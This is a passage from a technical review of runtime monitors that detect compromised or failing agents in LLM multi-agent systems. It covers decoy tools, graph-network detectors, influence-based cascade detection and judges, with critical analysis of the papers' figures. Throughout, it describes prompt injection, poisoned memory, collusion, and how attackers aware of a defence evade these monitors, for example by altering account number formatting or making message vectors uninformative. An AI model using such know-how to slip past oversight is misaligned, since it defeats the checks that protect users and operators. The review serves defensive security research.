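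This requires much more detailed labels than PrefixGuard does. For some of the roughly 2,300 training and test runs, the researchers inserted an error into a good run, so they knew where it was. For natural failures, several language-model judges proposed a decisive step and others checked it. The model first trained on pairs of prefixes that differed only by the decisive step, and learned to continue on one and raise an alarm on the other. It then practised on prefixes and received a higher reward the closer its answer was to the correct step.

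On test runs from the same collection, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of good ones. AgentForesight's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms. Its false-alarm rate could be higher in everyday use, because the researchers had removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its goal, and working agents often recover from such slips.

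AgentForesight also reported the best results on part of Who&When, with 57.7% of steps and 73.1% of agents correct, compared with 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 and 19 correct answers out of 26 runs for AgentForesight, and 16 and 28 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, which suggests that the scores include only runs in which each model raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight was right more often when it raised an alarm, but it missed many failures and did not find more faulty steps overall than GPT-4.1.

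Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *TrajAD*, with a 4-billion-parameter model and far more data. They started with about 32,000 good runs and made a faulty version of each by having a language model alter one step and then continue the run consistently with the error. The faults included wrong reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. People who checked 500 of the runs agreed with 94.5% of the recorded error locations.

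TrajAD detected anomalies with 83% precision and 82% recall. In 54% of faulty runs, it both identified the correct step and quoted roughly the right content. Untrained models did both in at most 9% of faulty runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required matching content because models could often guess the step number without detecting the error.

They also trained a version without any examples from simulated household tasks and tested it on those tasks. It detected errors almost as well as the fully trained version (an F1 of 83% compared with 84%), but its accuracy in locating them fell from 53% to 38%. A company could expect this kind of verifier to notice trouble in a new type of task more reliably than it could locate the cause. Results were better with 50,000 training runs than with 60,000, and a model twice the size did worse.

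Locating the error should allow a rollback, in which the system returns to the state just before the faulty step and tries again. TrajAD's design includes this, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it made any failed runs succeed. A rollback can restore a database or a file but cannot unsend an email. The agent may also repeat its mistake on the retry, as Wang and colleagues expected in many of the failed runs they studied.

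### Decoy tools

A monitor can also detect a compromised agent without any baseline. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools to an agent's tool list, with names such as "export_all_user_data". No legitimate task needs them, so a call to one suggests that the agent is following an attacker's instruction. AgentShield also plants fake credentials, such as passwords, and raises an alarm if one appears in an outgoing call. It also compares values such as email domains and bank account numbers with an allowlist. All three checks happen before the tool runs and together add less than 50 milliseconds.

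Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four language models. AgentShield raised alarms in 26% to 37% of the attempts, but the models had refused many of the others. Of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield detected 117, or 91%. The paper also reports that AgentShield detected all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but a later table gives that model's attack success rate as zero, so the figure is unreliable. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

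The allowlist was triggered far more often than the decoy tools, 120 times to 15 on GPT-4o-mini and 105 to zero on Llama 3.3. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends on a complete list of approved values, which a company would have to update as it gained suppliers and customers.

Attackers who knew about the defence had limited success. The researchers wrote 48 attacks to test this, some of which named the decoy tools or described all three checks, and ran each one repeatedly on every model. AgentShield detected all 43 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, but missed 5 of 17 on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. It missed the ones on Llama because extra spaces in bank account numbers prevented an exact match. Agents sometimes called a decoy tool even when the attack warned them that it was a trap.

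In the contract theft, the planted instruction needed only the usual file and email tools, so the agent would not have touched the decoys. The allowlist would have caught the theft if it contained only the suppliers' real addresses, but not if the contract had gone to an approved supplier who had no right to see it. None of the three checks would have caught the wrong film price.

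## Finding a compromised agent from the messages

When several agents exchange messages, a monitor can compare them and look for an agent whose messages don't fit with the rest. If it correctly identifies the compromised agent, the system can cut that agent off and let the others finish the task. Most such monitors use a graph neural network, which takes in the messages and who sends them to whom.

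### From messages to a graph

The monitor first turns the conversation into a graph. Each agent is a node, and each channel between two agents is an edge that points from sender to recipient. A text model converts every message into an embedding, or message vector.

In an invented example, a buyer asks four agents whether the price of film is reasonable. Agent B is a hub that exchanges messages with A, C and D, which do not write to each other. A, B and C discuss the price, but D is compromised and presses for a copy of the contract. Real message vectors contain hundreds of numbers, few with an obvious meaning, but the vectors here contain only two. The first number is high for messages about prices, and the second is high for messages about the contract.

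One round of the network works like this:

1. The network averages the vectors of the messages that each agent receives.
2. It averages the result with the agent's own vector.
3. A scoring function converts the combined vector into a probability that the agent is compromised. If the vector is (*x*, *y*), the function here is 1/(1 + e^(−8(*y* − *x*))).

| Agent | Own message | Average received | After one round | Attack probability |
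|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.002 |
| B (hub) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.02 |
| C | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.004 |
| D | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.69 |

B's score is higher than A's and C's because B received D's message. A second round would raise the second number in A's vector from 0.10 to 0.18, mostly because D's influence would reach A through B. Each extra round therefore lets agents one hop further away affect an agent's vector.

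Averaging also has a drawback. It moved D's vector much closer to the others, and after many rounds all four agents would look alike. A real network learns its weights during training instead of using fixed halves, and some designs add each agent's original vector back in to keep the agents distinct.

### Training on labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a graph network on conversations in which the attackers were known. Each agent has a vector that summarises everything it has written so far, and each edge has one that summarises the messages sent along it. After every round, G-Safeguard estimates the probability that each agent is compromised and cuts the outgoing connections of suspicious agents.

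In most of the tests, the agents debated a quiz question. Each agent answered it, then read its neighbours' answers and revised its own over three further rounds. Attackers tried to mislead the group through injected instructions or false entries in an agent's memory. Other tests used malicious instructions that targeted the agents' tools. The attack success rate was the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, so it also included honest mistakes.

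With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain and injected instructions, this share started at 29% on common-sense questions. After three rounds, it was 46% without a defence and 28% with G-Safeguard, so the defence stopped the errors from spreading but left the share near its starting level. With DeepSeek-V3 agents in a random network, G-Safeguard reduced the final share from 76% to 32%. However, the success rate of tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it, depending on the topology.

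G-Safeguard can also monitor groups larger than those in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, the attack success rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 51% without a defence.

Its main weakness is its need for examples of the right attacks. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained G-Safeguard on injected instructions and tested it on poisoned memories. Its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when the training and test attacks matched. (AUROC here compares compromised agents with honest ones, not bad runs with good ones.)

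### Learning without examples of attacks

BlindGuard learns only from conversations that contain no attacks. It describes each agent by joining three vectors: the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average for the whole group.

Miao and colleagues gave the network abnormal examples by adding noise to some of the vectors. The noise was 80% as long as the original vector and pointed in a random direction. Training pulls the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the noisy ones away. In use, an agent's anomaly score rises as its vector becomes less similar to the others.

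The researchers compromised exactly three agents in every test and set BlindGuard to flag the three with the highest scores and cut their connections. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 for injected instructions on mathematics questions to 0.94 for tool attacks. On poisoned memories, BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79, better than G-Safeguard did after training on a different attack. BlindGuard added about two seconds to a three-round conversation that normally took 32 seconds.

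Much of this performance comes from comparing the texts. When Miao and colleagues calculated the same anomaly score from the raw message vectors, without a trained network, AUROC for injected instructions was 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the full system. In the random network, the raw vectors did slightly better than the full system.

The score treats whatever most agents write as normal. On one test question about homework, BlindGuard therefore missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible reservations, and flagged honest agents that made unusual assumptions or laid out their calculations differently. This could be a serious problem in the film task, where the agents have different jobs and should write different things. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on agents with different roles and reported more than 80% accuracy in recognising attackers, but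 those agents still worked on quiz questions.

A defence can succeed even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one run with a star topology, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest hub. The attack still failed to spread because the other agents could only reach each other through that hub.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also avoids attack labels. It represents a conversation as a graph that changes from round to round. Like LumiMAS, it flags whatever its network reconstructs poorly as anomalous, but it reconstructs the connections between agents as well as the agents' vectors.

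### Finding the suspicious words

A single vector for a long message can hide a short malicious instruction, so XG-Guard (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*) also makes a vector for each token. It averages the vectors across all agents to represent the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent and each token is from that theme. Like BlindGuard, it trains only on normal conversations. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than another's.

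XG-Guard's final score for an agent is *s* + *c* × *w*, where *s* is the score from whole messages and *w* is the score from words. The weight *c* is the covariance between the two scores across agents, which is positive if they tend to rank the same agents as suspicious and negative if they tend to disagree. A negative weight reverses the word score, which can help because a few striking words may pull the theme towards the attacker and make the honest agents look like the outliers.

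The weighting matters a lot. For tool attacks in a star topology, AUROC was 0.99 with the full method and 0.91 without the word scores. When Pan and colleagues used a simple average of the two scores, AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

An investigator can also use the word scores to find phrases to check. In the published examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because the text model stores information about nearby words in those tokens.

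The table shows Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain. Each detector's cells give AUROC, then the attack success rate after three rounds. Of the three detectors, only G-Safeguard learned from labelled attacks.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, common-sense questions | 43% | 1.00 / 20% | 0.78 / 24% | 0.87 / 22% |
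| Injected instructions, general knowledge | 34% | 0.98 / 17% | 0.84 / 20% | 0.95 / 18% |
| Injected instructions, mathematics | 14% | 0.99 / 9% | 0.65 / 11% | 0.98 / 9% |
| Tool attacks | 46% | 1.00 / 9% | 0.85 / 17% | 1.00 / 9% |
| Poisoned memory, open questions | 20% | 1.00 / 4% | 0.81 / 15% | 1.00 / 4% |
| Poisoned memory, common-sense questions | 21% | 0.96 / 6% | 0.71 / 12% | 0.91 / 3% |

XG-Guard nearly matched G-Safeguard on most attacks. Pan and colleagues write that its AUROC exceeded 0.90 in every setting, but their results include 0.87 for the chain and just under 0.90 for the tree.

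A large difference in AUROC sometimes has little effect on the attack success rate. In the first row, G-Safeguard identified the attackers perfectly and BlindGuard did not, yet the attack success rates against them differ by only four points. Even with perfect detection, 20% of answers were wrong or malicious, partly because honest agents make mistakes and partly because attackers can influence other agents before the first check.

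### Testing a message before delivery

All of these detectors wait until an agent has written something suspicious and then isolate it. That is too late if the agent has already emailed a contract. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead estimate what a message would do to the group before they let it through:

1. SAIGuard represents the current state of each agent as a vector and attaches the new message to the vector of its intended recipient.
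2. A graph network with two layers estimates how the message would affect the recipient and agents up to two hops away.
3. A second network, trained on normal runs, tries to rebuild the resulting vectors.
4. If the error is too large for any agent or for the group as a whole, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to write it again.

SAIGuard simulates vectors without running the agents' language models, so it cannot determine what an agent would write in response.

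The limit for each type of error is *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × *d*, where *m* is the median error in normal runs and *d* is the median distance from *m*. If five normal errors are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9, the median is 1.2, the median distance is 0.1 and the limit is about 1.64. The large value barely affects the limit, which is useful if it came from an undetected attack. But if it came from a rare legitimate message, a similar message would cause a false alarm. Shi and colleagues calculated the limits from the same runs that trained the network. Networks usually rebuild familiar data better than new data, so these limits may be too low.

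The tests used eight agents and three attacks per run. Averaged over four types of attack and four topologies, the attack success rate was 35% without a defence, 17% with XG-Guard and 5% with SAIGuard. Task accuracy was 64%, 80% and 90%, respectively. The biggest improvement was on poisoned memories, where attacks succeeded 39% of the time with XG-Guard and 3% with SAIGuard. When attackers altered messages in transit, no attacks succeeded with SAIGuard.

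When SAIGuard detects an attack on an agent's prompt, it replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one so the agent can go back to work, whereas the other methods cut the agent off. The comparison therefore favours SAIGuard, and some of its gain in accuracy may come from the repair rather than from better detection. A company can make the same repair only if it has a clean version of the prompt.

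In a test on poisoned memories, SAIGuard identified dangerous messages with 98.4% precision and a 99.0% detection rate, for an F1 of 0.987. Without its simulation of how a message would spread, F1 was still 0.960, so most of the evidence was apparently available without it, at least for these attacks.

### A language model that reads the graph

The preceding methods mainly compare agents' text. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge the whole execution graph, in which agents and tools are nodes, and messages and tool calls are edges. It first uses the system's configuration to map the permitted connections, then adds the actual messages and calls as they happen.

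It checks the graph's nodes for agents that exceed their role, invent tool calls or follow attempts to override their instructions. It checks the edges for hidden instructions and for messages that take the conversation away from its purpose. It checks paths by comparing their sequence of nodes with a library of known attack routes. A language model drafts the library from the agents' roles and permissions, and security experts correct it and add to it.

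If a path matches a known attack, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks with a lower alarm threshold. If they still find nothing, it sends the case to a person. In the contract theft, a route from a web page through the contracts folder to an outside address could trigger these repeat checks if someone had added that route to the library.

The first case study by He and colleagues, an email assistant, shows why a message's route alone is not enough to detect an attack. In one attack, a malicious email passed from the classifying agent to the replying agent, which then sent false information. The assistant's ordinary automatic replies take the same route, so SentinelAgent also had to examine what the messages said and who would receive the reply. In the second case study, a request to summarise a document led Magentic-One's coding agent to run code that stole data.

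SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but the evaluation gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the researchers built the email traces themselves. The researchers also assume that attackers cannot compromise the monitor, even though its language models read the same hostile text as the agents.

### When compromised agents work together

Collusion is a particular problem for detectors that treat the majority as normal. If five of eight agents gave the same false answer, the three honest agents would be the outliers. GroupGuard is designed to defend against colluding agents.

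Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on a milder form of collusion, in which one attacker behaved conspicuously to draw attention away from the others. In a star topology, the attack success rate after three rounds was 36% without a defence, 20% with G-Safeguard and 17% with BlindGuard. In a chain, the figures were 32%, 20% and 19%. Both defences helped, but the difference between them is too small to show that BlindGuard handles collusion better. The test also used only three attackers, so honest agents were still in the majority.

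### Detecting a compromised agent from its activations

A detector reported in July 2026 examines a model's activations instead of its messages. It builds a prototype (a typical pattern of activations) from clean traces and compares new activations with it. Its F1 was 0.95 at the chosen threshold.

With an F1 of 0.95, the detector misses 5% of attacks and 5% of its alarms are false if its precision and detection rate are equal. If either figure is 100%, the other is about 90%. The detector's F1 would be lower where attacks are rarer, because its precision would fall.

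The method requires access to the model's internal computations, so it might monitor only part of a chain that combines models from several companies. Each model would also need its own prototype, because different models represent the same text with different activations.

### Three suspects in every run

In the tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, the detector flags the three highest-scoring agents in every run. Under this rule, a perfect detector makes no mistakes when there are exactly three attackers, but it flags three honest agents when there are none.

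Because the rule flags three agents in every run, its false-alarm rate in eight-agent runs without an attack is 37.5% per agent and 100% per run. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain an attack with three compromised agents. Even if the rule caught every compromised agent, only 30 of its 3,000 flags would be right, a precision of 1%. If a run had only one attacker, at least two honest agents would lose their connections. In the film task, which has three working agents, the rule would cut off all of them every week.

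Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on clean questions, but they measured whether the group still gave the right answer rather than how many honest agents the detector flagged. Accuracy on one set was 90% without a defence and 88% to 90% with BlindGuard, and on the other it was 100% in both cases. This is reassuring for a group in which every agent answers the same question, because the others can make up for the loss of three honest agents. A chain, however, has no spare agent to take over when the research agent is cut off. Pan and colleagues report no test on clean runs.

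A fixed threshold avoids the problem because it allows the monitor to flag no agents. Miao and colleagues tried one, and for injected instructions the results were similar to those of the three-agent rule. But for poisoned memories in a star topology, the attack success rate was 16% with the threshold and 9% with the three-agent rule. They also note that some of the older detectors they tested can give nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold would flag almost the whole group.

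SAIGuard sets its thresholds from normal runs and can let a clean run finish without flagging anything. If three in every eight messages in its detection test were dangerous, as the setup suggests, its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless messages. At that rate, a clean run of 32 messages would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. Asking an agent to rewrite one message is less disruptive than cutting the agent off.

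The three-agent rule also affects how to read the AUROC values for BlindGuard and XG-Guard. The spacing between nearly all of these values is consistent with calculating them from the three flags per run over about 60 runs, rather than from the underlying scores. If so, the share of attackers found is (AUROC − 0.2)/0.8. BlindGuard's 0.78 in the first row of the table would mean that it found 72% of the attackers and that 28% of its flags fell on honest agents. XG-Guard's 0.87 would mean that it found 84% of the attackers.

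BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard also share several authors and much of their test setup, so their results are less independent than those of three unrelated papers would be, although CASPIAN, a detector covered in the next section, provides a further comparison.

### When message vectors stop being informative

If a malicious message and an honest one have almost the same vector, a detector that receives only vectors cannot tell them apart, however well it models the connections between agents. The vectors can be this similar even when the attacker has not tried to make them so. The wrong film price is an example, because Zavrak's tests showed that replacing one value barely changes an embedding.

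Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against attackers that tried to write more like honest agents. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84, about the same as the 0.75 to 0.86 for the ordinary attack. But they describe the attackers' strategy as simple and acknowledge that a message crafted to stay close to normal ones could get past the detector. Research published in May 2026 found that adaptive attackers can make message vectors uninformative. Good results against attackers who do not know about the detector are therefore weak evidence that it will stop attackers who do.

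A monitor can also use information that the text does not contain, such as how confident the model was in what it wrote. It can estimate this from the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, if the provider makes them available. High confidence does not mean that a message is true, however, because an agent that has accepted a wrong price from a trusted source may repeat it with high confidence.

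A node-contribution method monitors what each agent contributes within the graph. Its monitor was 81% to 82% accurate against attackers who knew about the defence. This suggests useful evidence can remain even when message vectors fail, but that accuracy would be too low for automatic blocking where attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained an attack, and the monitor correctly classified 82% of the attacked runs and 82% of the clean ones, it would raise about 8 correct alarms and 178 false ones.

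## Detecting a cascade while it grows

A cascade can involve many small changes that are each too weak to trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor tracks ten links between agents and raises an alarm when the influence on any one link is three standard deviations above normal. (The standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies.) If every link is one standard deviation above normal, there is no alarm. But if the links normally vary independently, their total is about 3.2 standard deviations above normal, because the ten increases add up to 10 while the total usually varies by only √10.

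Totals can also hide a problem in a single link. If one link is 3.5 standard deviations above normal and the other nine are unchanged, the total rises by only 1.1 standard deviations. A system-wide monitor therefore works best alongside checks on individual messages and tool calls.

A cascade can also move between different kinds of activity. The contract theft involved a web page, messages, a file and an email, so a monitor that reads only messages would miss part of it.

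CASPIAN, a detector from May 2026, estimates how strongly the agents influence each other and raises an alarm when the overall pattern of influence changes in certain ways. It needs no examples of attacks and no training before use.

### Estimating influence on four channels

CASPIAN converts the system's logs into events that connect a source agent to a target agent. Each event belongs to one of four channels:

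- **Messages:** the text, the sender and the recipient.
- **Memory:** what an agent wrote or read, and which stored item it used.
- **Tools:** the tool's name, its arguments and its result.
- **Execution:** token use, delays, errors and whether the agent finished.

A message to a group becomes a separate event for each agent that can read it. For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN then does the following at every turn:

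1. It averages the turn's events into one vector for the source and one for the target.
2. It retrieves a running average of the target's earlier behaviour on that channel.
3. It estimates how much of the target's current behaviour this average predicts and subtracts that part.
4. It measures how strongly the remainder depends on what the source did. The result is the influence score.
5. It adds the current behaviour to the running average.

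The score approximates the conditional mutual information *I(u; v | h)*, where *u* is the source's activity, *v* is the target's activity and *h* is the target's history. This quantity is zero if the source's activity doesn't help predict the target's activity beyond what the target's history already does. In the film task, the analyst agent queries the purchasing database every week, so another query adds little to the research agent's influence score. Opening the contracts folder is much harder to predict from the analyst agent's history, so the score can rise if the analyst agent opens it after a note requesting the contract.

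This kind of influence is a statistical association, so if an orchestrator gives two agents the same new instruction and one acts a turn earlier, that agent may appear to influence the other. Estimating an association also takes repeated observations, and the research agent sends the analyst agent only one message per run. The CASPIAN paper acknowledges that attacks through tools and memory need several turns to build up a strong enough signal. A short chain may finish before the signal is strong enough.

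### From the influence matrix to an alarm

CASPIAN combines the four channels into one matrix, in which each entry is the influence of one agent on another. It adjusts the entries for the number of connections each agent has, so that highly connected agents don't dominate. It then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, *λ₁* and *λ₂*, which measure the strength of the two strongest separate patterns of influence. If one agent influences all the others and no other agent has any influence, there is only one pattern and *λ₂* is zero.

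In a one-way chain of three agents, the two singular values equal the strengths of the two links, so they are informative even though the spectral radius from Xie and colleagues' model is always zero for such a chain.

Ignoring the orchestrator, suppose the research agent's influence on the analyst agent is 1.0 and the analyst agent's influence on the email agent is 0.3. One turn later, they rise to 1.2 and 0.6.

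| Quantity | Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | *λ₁* + *λ₂* | 1.3 | 1.8 | Grows 1.38-fold |
| Coupling ratio | *λ₂*/*λ₁* | 0.3 | 0.5 | Rises by 0.2 |
| Gap | 1 − *λ₂*/*λ₁* | 0.7 | 0.5 | Shrinks by 0.2 |

The gap shrinks as the second pattern of influence approaches the first in strength. CASPIAN treats this as a sign that parts of the system that used to act separately are becoming coupled. In the researchers' experiments, the gap stayed large in normal runs. It shrank by an average of 59% in attacks that spread through messages, 74% in attacks through tools and memory, and 85% in attacks involving several coordinated agents.

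CASPIAN uses four rules to decide whether such a change is a cascade:

- **WATCH** holds if the energy grew, the gap shrank and *λ₁* rose. All three happened in the example.
- **PhaseShift** is meant to detect an abrupt change in the structure of influence.
- **CrossChannel** holds if the influence is spread widely enough over the channels. CASPIAN measures the spread by entropy, scaled to run from 0 for a single channel to 1 for an even spread over all four. The default threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to an even split between two channels.
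- **WeakLink** checks that the cascade has a usable route. A route is only as strong as its weakest link, so CASPIAN finds the route with the strongest weakest link and compares that link with the typical influence in the network.

CASPIAN raises an alarm immediately if WATCH and WeakLink both hold and at least one of PhaseShift and CrossChannel also holds. If WATCH holds but the full test for an immediate alarm fails, CASPIAN waits. The waiting window includes the current turn, and its length in turns is 1 divided by the gap, rounded up, which gives two turns in the example. At the end of the window, CASPIAN raises an alarm if WATCH held in at least half of the turns and either PhaseShift or CrossChannel held at least once.

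### A rule that adds nothing

The gap is 1 minus the coupling ratio, so WATCH can hold only if the ratio has risen. The ratio must have been below 1 before it rose, because *λ₂* is never larger than *λ₁* and the ratio therefore never exceeds 1. As printed, PhaseShift holds whenever the ratio rises from a value below 1, however slightly. PhaseShift therefore holds whenever WATCH does and adds nothing to it.

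This also makes CrossChannel redundant, because the rules require only one of the two. An immediate alarm depends only on WATCH and WeakLink, and a delayed alarm only on how often WATCH holds.

In the example, even the delayed check cannot change the outcome. WATCH held in the first of the two turns, which is already half of the window, so an alarm will follow on the next turn whatever the agents do. The same is true whenever the coupling ratio is 0.5 or less. A harmless fluctuation that satisfied WATCH for a single turn would trigger an alarm.

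The researchers report that raising the entropy threshold for CrossChannel from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of attacks detected within five turns from 75.2% to 71.0%. Under the rules as printed, changing this threshold would have no effect on the alarms. The pseudocode in the appendix combines the rules in the same way as the main text, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The software that produced the results may use a stricter version of PhaseShift. An engineer who wants to reproduce the results should check the code, because the printed formulas describe a different detector.

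The main text and the pseudocode also differ on longer windows. In the main text, CASPIAN abandons a possible cascade if WATCH stops holding before the window ends. In the pseudocode, it waits until the window ends and then counts the turns.

AUROC requires a score for each run, which yes-or-no rules don't provide, so the researchers scored each run by its strongest evidence of spread at any turn. They used the same score to measure the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Both figures therefore describe a decision made after the whole run.

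Early detection, by contrast, depends on the first alarm that the rules raise during the run. The published metrics do not include a false-alarm rate for these first alarms. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore cannot be assumed to apply to CASPIAN's early-detection results, some of which may come with many more false alarms.

Taking the strongest evidence from a whole run may also give longer runs higher scores, because they have more chances to produce a high value. This is worth checking because, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a detector that only counted steps separated failed test runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The CASPIAN comparison does not include a step-counting baseline.

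### Results on 2,908 runs

The researchers tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 169 benign and 558 with attacks, and ran each one in four frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate. The scenarios came from TAMAS and from ACIArena, a benchmark of attacks in which injected instructions spread between agents. Most of the agents used GPT-5.4.

The table gives results for AutoGen. The guardrails check text for malicious instructions, the judges are language models that assess the run, and the graph detectors are the ones from the previous section.

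| Detector | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (guardrail) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 0.618 |
| PromptArmor (guardrail) | 36.1% | 25.1% | 0.664 |
| Judge, one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% | 0.694 |
| Judge, last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% | 0.763 |
| Judge, whole run | 71.3% | – | 0.811 |
| G-Safeguard (graph) | 61.6% | 48.2% | 0.802 |
| GUARDIAN (graph) | 63.2% | 49.8% | 0.818 |
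| BlindGuard (graph) | 64.5% | 52.1% | 0.815 |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% | 0.942 |

CASPIAN's lead over the other detectors is large, but its false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 169 of the AutoGen runs were benign, so a 5% rate means about eight false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. The researchers' confidence interval for the detection rate, 84.0% to 89.6%, matches a simple formula based only on the 558 attacks, so it apparently leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold.

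CASPIAN's figures for LLM Debate are inconsistent. In the comparison with other detectors, it has an AUROC of 0.915 and a detection rate of 84.2%. But in the breakdown by attack type, no AUROC is above 0.894 and no detection rate is above 76.1%. A separate test of different language models gives an AUROC of 0.875. CASPIAN would still be ahead at the lower values, since the other detectors' best AUROC was 0.802 and their best detection rate was 68.6%.

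CASPIAN's extra sources of data may account for much of its advantage. When it used only messages, its average detection rate across the benchmarks and frameworks fell from 79.0% to 61.2%, and the share of attacks it detected within five turns fell from 74.3% to 60.6%. Adding memory and tool data raised the detection rate to 75.3%, and adding execution data brought it back to 79.0%. BlindGuard, an older method that reads only messages, detected 64.5% of attacks on AutoGen and 61.2% on LLM Debate, so CASPIAN may be no better at detecting attacks when both use the same kind of data.

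The detection rate fell to 53.4% when the researchers replaced the influence scores with simple similarity between the agents' vectors, even though this version had all four channels.

CASPIAN makes no extra language-model calls. It added 84 milliseconds to an average turn of 12.8 seconds in benign TAMAS runs, and 287 milliseconds to a turn of 29.8 seconds in successful ACIArena attacks. The overhead was below 1% in every setting. These times were measured on small teams, and the computation needed to find the singular values can grow with the cube of the number of agents.

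The researchers warn that CASPIAN will perform worse if some channels are missing from the logs. They have not tested it against adaptive attackers, who might spread their influence slowly or over many links. All the harmful scenarios were attacks, so the results are little evidence of how well CASPIAN detects accidental cascades. It might miss the wrong film price, for example.

### Language-model judges during a run

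A judge that reads more of the run detects more attacks, but it may detect them later. In the CASPIAN tests, letting the judge read ten turns instead of one raised its detection rate from 41.2% to 61.2%. The judge that read the whole run had an even higher detection rate, but it could detect attacks only after the run was over.

A judge could instead read the entire prefix after every step. This is expensive, because it reads the early steps again each time.

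Checking after every step also gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of good prefixes and its errors are independent, it will flag 46% of good 12-step runs. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43.2% of good runs in the AgentForesight tests.

For those tests, Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model identified the exact step of the decisive error, using an F1 score that also penalised alarms at the wrong step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6, Gemini 3 Flash 29.7, GPT-4.1 27.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 25.5. AgentForesight, the small model trained for the task, scored 66.4. General models with only three or four billion parameters raised an alarm on nearly every good run.

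AgentDebug, a tool designed to find the cause of a failure after the run, did even worse. Zhang and colleagues gave it the complete runs and the same underlying model that AgentForesight started from, and it scored 9.6. Tools of this kind normally assume that a run has failed, whereas an online judge also has to recognise when nothing is wrong.

Some failures are hard to judge even from the full transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge of customer-service runs, in which success depended on the final state of a database. The judge called 99% of the runs failures. Using the probability it assigned to each verdict as a score gave an AUROC of 0.43, no better than guessing. A polite message that hands the customer over to a person can end a successful run or a failed one, so the text may not show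 whether the run succeeded. A monitor that could query the database would have better evidence.

### Naming the origin while the run continues

When CASPIAN raises an alarm, it uses the influence scores it has already calculated to name three agents:

- The **origin** has the most outgoing influence when WATCH first holds.
- The **amplifier** has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, summed over the turns up to the alarm.
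- The **bridge** has the highest product of outgoing and incoming influence over the same turns.

In the film example, the research agent is the origin because its outgoing influence is 1.2, against the analyst agent's 0.6. The analyst agent is the bridge because it is the only one with both incoming and outgoing influence. But the research agent is also the amplifier, because it has no incoming influence, which makes its ratio of outgoing to incoming influence enormous. The same would be true of the first agent in any one-way chain. The formula makes more sense in networks where agents also write back to each other.

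The researchers checked these answers against the attack specifications and execution logs. The origin was the agent that received the planted instruction or corrupted data. They counted only successful cascades and tested three frameworks on each of the two benchmarks.

| What CASPIAN identified | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| Amplifier | 68.9% | 80.7% |
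| Bridge | 65.0% | 73.4% |
| All three | 32.6% | 50.9% |

Results for identifying the origin of the cascade were highest on AutoGen and lowest on LLM Debate. Bridges were harder to identify because busy hubs also have heavy incoming and outgoing influence, even when they do not carry the attack. The answers came an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the cascade began.

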